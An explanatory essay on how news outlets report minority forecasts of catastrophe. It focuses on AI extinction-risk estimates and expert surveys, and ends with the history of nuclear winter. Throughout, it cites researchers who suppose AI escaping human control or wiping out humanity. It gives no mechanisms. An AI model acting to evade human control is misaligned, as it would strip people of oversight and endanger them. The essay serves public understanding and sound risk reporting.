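# How journalists present confident minority forecasts of catastrophe

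## What these forecasts are and the choices a newsroom faces

Experts sometimes predict a disaster that most of their colleagues doubt or think much less likely. They have made such forecasts about nuclear war, earthquakes, climate change and pandemics, and now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). A minority forecast is a prediction that only a small share of a named group of experts holds. Few members of the public can check one, so their view of it depends a good deal on how journalists report it.

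In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. The post had 24 million views by the time Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), then publicly backed Coxon. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

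An editor has to decide whether to report the forecast at all. The figure is a personal estimate, so the science desk's usual routine of sending the paper to an independent expert does not apply. But it is newsworthy that the head of alignment at a leading AI company thinks the industry might kill everyone.

A newsroom also has to choose whom to quote beside Hubinger. Zeteo chose nine experts who all gave warnings, so a reader can't tell whether they represent most of the field or a small part of it. Another editor might call Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field whose risk estimate *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists as below 0.01%. Quoting only Hubinger and LeCun would make the field look evenly split.

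A story that reports a probability also needs to state the outcome, the deadline and any conditions the forecaster attached. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the ten-year deadline out of its headline, while Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher figures from other researchers, along with the caveats attached to them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if governments do not regulate and companies do not agree to slow down. A story that lists 10%, 50% and 70% together is comparing forecasts with different deadlines and conditions.

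Headlines can also change which outcome is being forecast. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano has also written that most people could die if that happens. Both statements are alarming, but neither is a forecast of the human extinction mentioned in the headline.

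Readers outside the field may misunderstand even an accurate "10%". Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), observed that AI researchers can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Ordinary readers compare it with the risks they accept from a plane or a drug, and take it as a safety warning.

### Confident, minority, catastrophe

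A forecast is confident if the forecaster gives a high probability or states the claim without hedges. Williams's 70% is confident by that test. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a confident forecast only that a serious risk exists, and is compatible with believing that humanity will probably be fine.

Whether a forecast is a minority one depends on the group, so readers can't interpret "few experts believe this" unless the reporter says which experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard whose organisers asked the audience a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers. The median researcher had answered 5%, while the median audience member, before the event began, chose the band from 40 to 60%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the wording differed slightly, but a forecast of 10% would have seemed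 low in that room.

A catastrophe is a loss so large that even a small probability of it matters. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing all of them equals 80 million deaths on average, and the ethical case for covering unlikely disasters starts from this calculation. Editors can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning of something that does not happen, and a missed warning is a real danger that nobody warned of or that people ignored.

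Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Researchers often call their estimate of this risk "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, and that there is no scientific method for setting the odds.

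### Possible, or nearly certain

News reports often merge two claims about AI. One is that human extinction is a real possibility, perhaps 5 or 10% likely or more. The other is that extinction is nearly certain unless AI development stops. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the second in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, drawing on secondary lists, gives Yudkowsky's estimate as over 95% and that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99.9%.

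People who hold either view can sign the same warning. They disagree about what is most likely to happen, and a survey that supports the first view does not support the second. The book's claim is also conditional on someone building superintelligence. A person could be 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone but think there is only a 50% chance that anyone builds it, which makes the overall chance of extinction by that route about 48%. An editor with room for one number in a headline has to choose between 95% and 48%.

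### What surveys of AI experts have found

The best-known evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Across three versions of the question, between 41 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so answers of 10% or more were about as common as lower ones.

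Few respondents were "nearly certain" of catastrophe. In a separate question, the team told everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Some 38% of respondents gave that outcome 10% or more, and another 20% gave it between 5 and 10%. If all of them had given the lowest answer in their bracket, they would account for 4.8 points of the mean. An answer of 90% or higher is at least 80 points above the 10% minimum for its bracket, so the remaining 4.2 points allow at most about one such answer in twenty. The true share is probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that everyone else gave the lowest answer in their bracket.

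Journalists reduced this to one figure. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented a median as the researchers' collective view and left disempowerment out of the headline. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought the chance was 5%, but 58% had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher.

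Critics objected to the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association who had declined to take part, said that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He added that some required respondents to assume that machines would be built which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions specified no mechanism by which AI would kill anyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Others noted that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had taken money from funders already worried about extinction.

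The defence of the survey's sampling is fairly good. Only 15% of the researchers the team contacted responded, but the team paid participants, kept hints about the content out of the invitation and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists are unlikely to have filled the sample. Seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of four differently worded questions gave a median of 5% and the other gave 10%.

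The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how long it would take machines to outperform humans at everything, and the typical answer was 17 years with one form of the question and 34 with another. They also cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The 5% is best read as a sign that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but it is not a reliable measure of the risk.

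It is also unclear how much thought goes into a typical answer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of disaster. This may be because thinking about the risk worries people or because worried people think about it more, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

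A feature in *Nature* in April 2026 reported a very different figure, 3%, from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). For that paper, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses, with a response rate of 7.6%. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%. Existential risk accounted for about 3%, and alignment and control for a further 4%.

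O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it hides researchers' uncertainty. An open question does avoid prompting respondents to think of extinction. But the 3% figure is the share who named extinction as their single greatest worry, not the probability of extinction or the share who think it possible. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may well worry more about disinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not", but a question about researchers' greatest worry isn't enough to support that conclusion.

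Both surveys are old for this field. The closest thing to a 2026 update is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a panel's answers from May and June. The panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction. It gave separate answers for a world of slow AI progress and one in which AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. The table lists these estimates alongside those from a 2022 forecasting exercise by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, and a figure from the prediction site Metaculus that appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Superforecasters are people with strong records on shorter-range questions.

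| Group | Event, by 2100 | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.38% (median) | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 3% (median) | Grace and colleagues |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | about 3% (from a mean) | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
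| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 10% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |

Open concern within AI companies is no longer confined to a few dissenters. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of a "real risk" of AI development outrunning human control. It gives no probability and does not mention extinction, and its signatories are self-selected. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ too much to measure the shift, and favouring a slowdown is different from estimating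 the probability of catastrophe, but an editor who relies on the 2023 figures alone may be understating the concern.

### Balance and the other terms

Balance is the newsroom norm of giving each side of a dispute a hearing. It becomes false balance when a report presents two positions as equally supported even though the evidence, or expert opinion, strongly favours one. Weight-of-evidence reporting covers the dispute and tells the audience how much evidence supports each side or how many experts agree with it.

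Which of these mistakes an AI story makes depends on the claim it covers. Researchers split roughly evenly on whether extinction is a real possibility, so interviewing one worried researcher and one sceptic represents the field tolerably well. But perhaps one researcher in twenty believed in 2023 that extinction was nearly certain, and the same two guests would give that view half the airtime.

Hedging means using words or numbers to show how uncertain a claim is, such as "may", a range or a probability. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject in a way that favors one reading of it. Comparing AI with an unsafe airliner and comparing it with science fiction are both frames. Interview framing is what the introduction, questions, follow-ups and choice of guests imply about a speaker's credibility and the claim's standing.

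Agenda-setting occurs when the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people and governments treat it as being. Heavy coverage of extinction can have this effect whether the reporting is careful or sloppy. To find out what journalists published, researchers use content analysis, in which they code a defined sample of news items by rules that other coders could apply.

### Calibration, and why extinction is a special case

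Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 separate events a 10% chance. If about ten occur, the forecaster is well calibrated; if thirty occur, the probabilities were too low. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 10% forecast allows for the event either happening or not.

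Years without a catastrophe can still change how much a reader should trust one forecaster over another. Suppose Ann puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, Bob at 1% and Carol at 95%, and ten years pass safely. Ann had given that result a 90% chance and Bob 99%, so a reader who began by trusting all three equally should now favour Bob over Ann by only 52 to 48. Carol had given it 5%, so the same reader should favour Bob over her by about 20 to 1. A safe decade is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain forecast for that decade, but weak evidence against a forecast of a modest risk. It doesn't test the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, which has no date and applies only if somebody builds superintelligence.

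Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is slightly too strong, as Carol's case shows, and forecasters also make shorter-term predictions that anyone can score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group whose median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the group also gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. Their record is a reason to take them seriously on the pace of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that progress will kill anyone.

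If an extinction forecast comes true, no one will be left to confirm it, so every living audience has seen only extinction forecasts that failed or are still pending. That record would look the same whether the warnings had been foolish or the world had been lucky. Judging whether a news report misled its audience therefore requires another benchmark, such as the spread of expert estimates. If a story about the 2023 survey leads readers to believe that most AI researchers expect extinction, it has misinformed them about the researchers, even if AI does later cause extinction.

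## Arguments about how much weight to give a minority warning

### Balance against reliability

The norm of balance can conflict with a journalist's duty to report what is most likely to be true. When one side of a scientific dispute has much better evidence, a reporter creates false balance by favouring neither side, but gives up balance by leaving the weaker side out. A few philosophers have worked on this conflict, although Jagannathan and Morse (2026) complain in *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity* that philosophers have largely neglected journalism.

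Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, explains how balance can mislead a sensible audience. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, a known climate change denier. Read refused, and the station replaced him. Terzian argues that the programme gave listeners reason to think that Foster was credible, because the BBC had invited him, and that the evidence was divided, because two apparently credible people disagreed. A listener who knows little climate science and trusts the BBC cannot easily discover that both inferences are wrong, and may reasonably end up undecided. Terzian therefore puts most of the blame on the broadcaster, which could have foreseen the result.

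There are good arguments for balance. Reporters often lack expertise in the subject they cover and can't tell who is right. Scientists value criticism from every direction. If editors printed only well-supported claims, they would exclude every new hypothesis, including early warnings, which often have little evidence because few people have looked for it.

Terzian counts Mikkel Gerken among the few philosophers who have assessed possible remedies. Gerken argues that scientists get special weight in public debate because scientific methods are usually more reliable than the alternatives on the questions they can address. Scientific support for a claim comes in degrees, and scientists can normally explain their reasons, so a reporter can usually tell the audience what kind of support each claim has and how strong it is. Gerken would let journalists report opposing views if they do this. Their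 reporting would then be balanced in that it includes several views, and reliable in that it favours the best supported. The condition applies only once a reporter has decided to include a view, so a story about earthquakes need not mention flat-Earthers.

This is close to weight-of-evidence reporting, but Gerken would rather journalists explain the experts' reasons than count the experts. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism described 12 children, while later studies that found no link covered hundreds of thousands. A reader learns more from that comparison than from hearing that most doctors disagree with Wakefield.

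The advice is harder to follow for a catastrophe that has never happened. Human extinction can't be studied in a trial, and experts disagree about how strong the arguments are, so a reporter who grades them is taking a side. It is easier to describe the kind of evidence, for example by saying that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement and not a measured frequency. Counting experts is easier still, although the count depends on which group the reporter picks.

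### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

Neither balance nor reliability accounts for what happens if the minority turns out to be right. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The argument is that how careful people should be depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. When one kind of mistake is much worse than another, the burden of proof should be unequal. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives two examples. Criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals because wrongful convictions are worse. Emergency rooms err in the other direction, testing many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they send home very few with heart attacks. On this view, wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would be about the worst mistake possible,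 so people who want to set the risk aside have to show that it is extremely unlikely, while people who want others to take it seriously have to show much less.

Price estimates that flying carries a risk of around one serious accident per 10 million flights, based on about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. Price treats that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the human species. The comparison is odd because a rate per flight is different from the chance of a single event. But the expert estimates of AI risk are so far above one in 10 million that the exact limit hardly matters.

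A bigger gap in the argument is that it leaves out what the person giving the warning wants done, which should also affect the bar. A precaution certain to prevent the disaster is worth taking if it does less harm than the disaster would, multiplied by the disaster's probability. The bar is therefore the precaution's harm divided by the disaster's. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, a precaution as harmful as 8,000 deaths is worth taking at any probability above one in a million, but one as harmful as 80 million deaths needs a probability above 1%. Publishing a news story does far less harm than halting an industry, so Price's principle makes a strong case for covering the risk but gives much less help in deciding whether to do what the forecasters ask.

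Price wrote the piece in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called talk of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted it with serious discussion of "actual risks". They also questioned motives, suggesting that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation.

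Price and Connelly (2023) had already replied within weeks, in *Nature and the Machines*. They argued that people can worry about two things at once, and that the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out a danger that many of the field's leading scientists took seriously. Price added in a later article that the most charitable excuse for the editors is that they had missed the principle altogether. Neither critic is neutral, because Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Connelly was running it when they wrote the reply.

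They are right about the wording, though. Contrasting existential risks with "actual" ones implies that existential risks are not real, and the editors offered no evidence strong enough to justify that, given the stakes. They could have argued for concentrating on present harms without making that claim. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, from 2025, recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent problems, but calls it crucial that policymakers also understand the existential threat. An editor could adopt that view, run ten stories on present harms for every one on extinction, and still satisfy Price. Others object to the coverage itself. The ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* fault both "spotlight-seeking luminaries" and the reporters who invite them.

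One of the two objections Price answers is that NASA's engineers had objective probabilities to work with and AI researchers do not. Price replies that the two cases differ only in degree, because the engineers had no large trials either, and people who manage risks routinely have to rely on rough expert judgement.

The other objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Price cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. Pascal thinks this very unlikely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until the tiny probability multiplied by the enormous reward is worth more than the wallet. If tiny probabilities of huge outcomes count, Pascal has to hand it over. By the same reasoning, anyone, however unreliable, could get on the front page by predicting a big enough disaster.

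Price calls this a reasonable point but replies that, in practice, people have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which rules out most cranks. Price adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". The evidence cited is a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, which is weak support because Bensinger polled people who worked on long-term AI risk and could be expected to worry about it. Grace and colleagues' median of 5%, from a much broader group, is better evidence. The reply therefore succeeds for AI, but it is less useful for a lone forecaster with good credentials and an unusual theory, where the answer depends mainly on how an outsider should judge expertise.

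### More attention or more belief

A doctor may order a heart test for a patient with mild chest pain while thinking it 98% likely that nothing is wrong. The serious harm that could come from missing a heart attack justifies the test, but it doesn't make a heart attack more likely.

Price's principle works the same way. A larger loss lowers the probability at which a risk deserves attention, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely. An expert's warning can be a good reason to raise one's estimate of how likely the disaster is, because the expert may know something, but an expert's prediction of a harmless event would be just as good a reason to raise one's estimate of that event.

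Price mostly respects this distinction, and says the argument is neutral on how likely an AI catastrophe is. But the article also recommends scepticism towards experts who are "overly dismissive" of the risk. That is fair if the expert says the risk is negligible, since it takes a great deal of evidence to be sure that something has a probability below one in 10 million. But it would be unfair to an expert who puts the risk at 1%, because the size of the disaster is no reason to think that 1% is less accurate than 10%.

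Doctors can pay attention to an unlikely danger without suggesting that it is likely more easily than editors can. If Terzian is right, readers take the decision to publish a warning as evidence that it is credible, so an editor who covers an unlikely disaster only because it would be so bad will also make some readers think it more likely. The editor can reduce this effect by stating in the story that most experts think the disaster improbable and that the paper is covering it because of how bad it would be.

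### One hundred experts

Different ways of reporting the same opinions can diverge widely. In an invented example, 100 experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Eighty say 2%, fifteen say 10% and five say 95%. The mean is (80 × 2 + 15 × 10 + 5 × 95) ÷ 100, or 7.85%.

| What the journalist reports | Figure a reader might take away |
|---|---|
| The mean of all 100 experts | 7.85% |
| The median expert | 2% |
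| One guest from each extreme, whom the reader averages | 48.5% |
| The mean without the five dissenters | about 3.3% |

False balance multiplies the mean forecast by six. Leaving out the dissenters cuts it by more than half. In a population of eight billion, the missing 4.6 percentage points amount to about 367 million expected deaths, so this error is also serious, even though it looks smaller.

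Reporting the median also discards the dissenters, though less obviously. The median would stay at 2% if all five changed their answer from 95% to 11%. The mean isn't the correct answer either, because it treats every expert as equally reliable. The five dissenters account for 475 of the 785 percentage points added up to calculate it, so it depends mostly on them. Giving each dissenter a tenth of an ordinary expert's weight lowers the mean to about 3.7%, while giving each triple weight raises it to about 15.8%.

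Printing the full split is most accurate and takes only one sentence: eighty forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, fifteen at 10% and five at 95%. Readers can then decide how far to trust the five.

The example also shows a limit to how far Price's argument supports the dissenters. Even the majority's estimate of 2% is 200,000 times one in 10 million, so the catastrophe would deserve coverage if the five had never spoken. The stakes alone are therefore no reason to choose one of the five as the guest, since an editor could make the same case for coverage by interviewing someone who says 2%.

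### Why confident outliers reach the news

Knowing why somebody might publish an extreme forecast helps in deciding how much weight the five deserve. The obvious reason is that the forecaster believes it, but *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) showed that economists could have reason to publish an extreme forecast they did not believe.

In one model of forecasting, all forecasters have the same information and agree on the probability of every outcome. An employer pays each of them a base wage, subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's error, and adds a bonus for publicity if the forecast is exactly right. Forecasters who are right share the publicity. If employers care only about accuracy, all forecasters predict the average outcome. If employers care only about publicity, each forecaster looks for a fairly likely outcome that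 few rivals have chosen, and the share of forecasts for each outcome ends up equal to its probability.

Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that there is a 5% chance of a recession, and they care only about publicity. Five of them will predict a recession. If only two did, each could expect more publicity than a forecaster predicting growth, so others would switch until the advantage disappeared. A newspaper reader would see five economists who seem sure that a recession is coming, even though all 100 think it probably isn't.

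Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from press coverage, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly advise their own managers, differed from it by 0.37 points. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records. Four firms beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none did so in both.

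This is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Independent forecasters may simply hold more unusual opinions, and unusual people may prefer to work for themselves. The type of employer explained only about a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect and mention a rival theory that forecasters stray from the consensus because they are sincerely overconfident.

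The model also fits extinction badly, because its forecasters gamble on getting publicity if they turn out to be right, and nobody can get publicity for correctly forecasting human extinction. Laster and colleagues mention another possibility that fits better, the "Rolodex hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, journalists who want a range of views keep the phone numbers of people who reliably supply the extremes, so a permanent pessimist gets calls whether or not the pessimism ever proves correct. That would reward someone who predicts extinction every year, and equally someone who always says there is nothing to worry about. Laster and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, and people who are rewarded for expressing a view may still sincerely hold it.

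The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the better known experts were and the more often journalists quoted them, the less reliable their guesses were likely to be, according to a summary by Louis Menand quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about 20 years, on 82,361 questions by the Journal of Accountancy's count. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

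Part of the explanation may be that the same habits make someone a good guest and a bad forecaster. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes two groups among Tetlock's experts. Members of the first applied a single big idea to many subjects, kept their explanations simple and were much more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible". A producer with a four-minute slot will probably prefer them to members of the second group, who used many tools and were comfortable with uncertainty.

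Tetlock's finding has limits. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Tackling Tetlock* that the results understate how much experts know in general, because the questions were deliberately difficult and controversial to avoid annoying the experts with easy ones. This objection has little force here, since the probability of a catastrophe is about as difficult and controversial as a question can be. A more serious limit is that Tetlock's experts mostly forecast political and economic events within a few years. Their record justifies some distrust of confident people on television, whether they call extinction certain or impossible, but it can't be used to work out whether a forecast of 95% should be 70% or 2%.

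### How a non-expert can judge rival experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice could choose between two experts without understanding their subject. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their past records, how many other experts agree with each, and what qualified people think of their competence.

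A novice usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, but can notice whether one expert answers a rival's objections while the rival just repeats the original claim. Goldman admits that this is only indirect evidence, since a skilled debater may be wrong. Live interviews make this evidence weaker because they reward quick answers.

The number of experts who hold a view is weaker evidence than it seems. If a guru has 100 disciples who would believe whatever the guru said, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have noticed a mistake. The five dissenters' agreement therefore counts for less if they all learned the argument from the same book, and the eighty's counts for less if most of them never examined the question and picked up the usual answer from colleagues. Field's finding that many AI experts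 have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety is a reason to worry about the eighty. It is just as easy to imagine the five sharing a source if they belong to a small community whose members read one another's work.

Credentials do little to settle the AI dispute because, as Price acknowledges, there are major figures on both sides. It helps a bit more to consider the interests of whoever is giving the warning. An employee who resigns to give a warning has made a sacrifice, while a company that advertises the dangerous power of its own product may be hoping to impress investors. But Price notes that safety experts bring unwelcome news as part of their job, and that people who stand to lose from it will attack their motives. Accusations of bias therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the warnings themselves.

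Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence, because a claim that a novice can't assess today may become easy to check later. Few people can verify an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, so novices can judge only the forecaster's record on nearer-term questions.

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy proposed more specific tests in *Warnings* (2017). They studied people whose warnings of disaster were ignored, including Ivor van Heerden on the flooding of New Orleans and Harry Markopolos on Bernard Madoff's fraud. They then listed features of the warning, the warner, the decision makers and the critics that suggest someone may be right and about to be ignored. The disaster may have no precedent, and it may be unclear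 which official is responsible for dealing with it. The warner is a proven technical expert who works from data and questions accepted opinion. The critics may have a professional stake in the old view, or may reject the warning as outlandish without addressing the evidence.

These are sensible things to look for, but Clarke and Eddy found them by starting from warnings that came true. Judging whether these features identify correct warnings also requires knowing how often they appear in mistaken ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 warnings are correct, and nine of those ten fit the profile. If 30% of the 990 mistaken warnings also fit it, that adds 297 false alarms. A warning that fits the profile then has about a 3% chance of being right, compared with 1% for warnings in general. Under Price's principle, a 3% chance could be ample reason to investigate, though it would be a poor reason to believe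 the forecaster.

Price's main historical example has the same weakness. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers argued for hours against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* because they feared that cold weather would make the seals in its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. The example shows that ignoring experts can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often engineers objected to launches that went well. The same article includes less selective evidence. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the programme's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer to the overall rate.

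Clarke and Eddy also applied their tests to people whose warnings were still unresolved in 2017, so readers can check the tests without hindsight. Their seven subjects included Alan Robock on nuclear winter, Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI and the journalist Laurie Garrett on pandemics. A pandemic arrived within three years, but many epidemiologists had expected one, so Garrett's success is weak evidence that the tests can identify the rare dissenter who is right when most colleagues are wrong.

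## Two case histories: nuclear winter and the 1990 New Madrid earthquake prediction

Nuclear winter first reached the public on 30 October 1983, when Carl Sagan, an astronomer well known from American television, wrote about it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky, freeze farmland and put the human species at risk. The scientific paper behind the article did not appear in *Science* until 23 December, nearly eight weeks later.

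Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan had worked out how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. Bombs set cities alight, and the fires send up black soot. High in the atmosphere, the soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air there and cools the ground below. Little rain forms at that height to wash the soot out, so the cold can last for months. The team calculated that an exchange of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tonnes of TNT) could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons might keep land below freezing for months if all of it fell on cities.

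These temperatures came from a model of a single column of air, without oceans, winds or seasons. The team said in the paper that the sea would keep coasts warmer, but a reader of *Parade* could not have judged how much the simplification mattered.

A publicity campaign followed. The day after the article came out, a two-day conference opened in Washington, whose organisers had hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli. Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich presented the findings there to officials and reporters, and American scientists discussed them by satellite with colleagues in Moscow. On 20 November about 100 million Americans watched ABC's *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan described nuclear winter in the studio discussion afterwards.

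Critics accused Sagan of going to the public before going to scientists. The accusation is only partly fair, because about 100 scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting in Massachusetts in April. But a reporter who wanted an outside opinion in early November would have had trouble getting one, because most of the experts who knew the work had been at the meeting and other experts could not yet read the paper in a journal.

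It is also hard to say whether nuclear winter was a minority forecast in 1983. Few atmospheric scientists had studied it, so an editor who wanted to report what most experts thought had few to consult. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had drawn attention to the smoke from a nuclear war only the year before. In December 1984 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that severe effects were a clear possibility and stressed how uncertain the calculations were.

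### From winter to autumn, and the Kuwait fires

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research replaced the single column with a three-dimensional model that included winds, seasons and the warmth of the oceans. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they reported well under half the cooling the 1983 paper found. They wrote that the theory's "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", and suggested that the weather would be closer to a nuclear fall than a nuclear winter, an idea that became known as "nuclear autumn".

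The phrase made the revised forecast sound milder than it was. Thompson and Schneider still thought that a nuclear war could ruin harvests and starve people in countries that took no part in it. A few nights of autumn temperatures in July can destroy a rice crop. They had rejected the claim that human extinction was a serious possibility, and Sagan's argument, in the same journal, that catastrophe might set in above a threshold of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. A reader who knew only the two nicknames could easily conclude that scientists had withdrawn the whole warning. That November, *The Wall Street Journal* ran an opinion article headlined "The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'".

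Sagan's next forecast did more damage. In January 1991, as war with Iraq began, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. ABC's *Nightline* had Sagan debate the atmospheric physicist Fred Singer, who expected the smoke to stay at about 3,000 feet and rain out within days. Iraqi troops later set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went black at noon and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but little smoke rose above about 20,000 feet, and the disruption in South Asia did not occur. Sagan later included this forecast in a list of mistakes by scientists.

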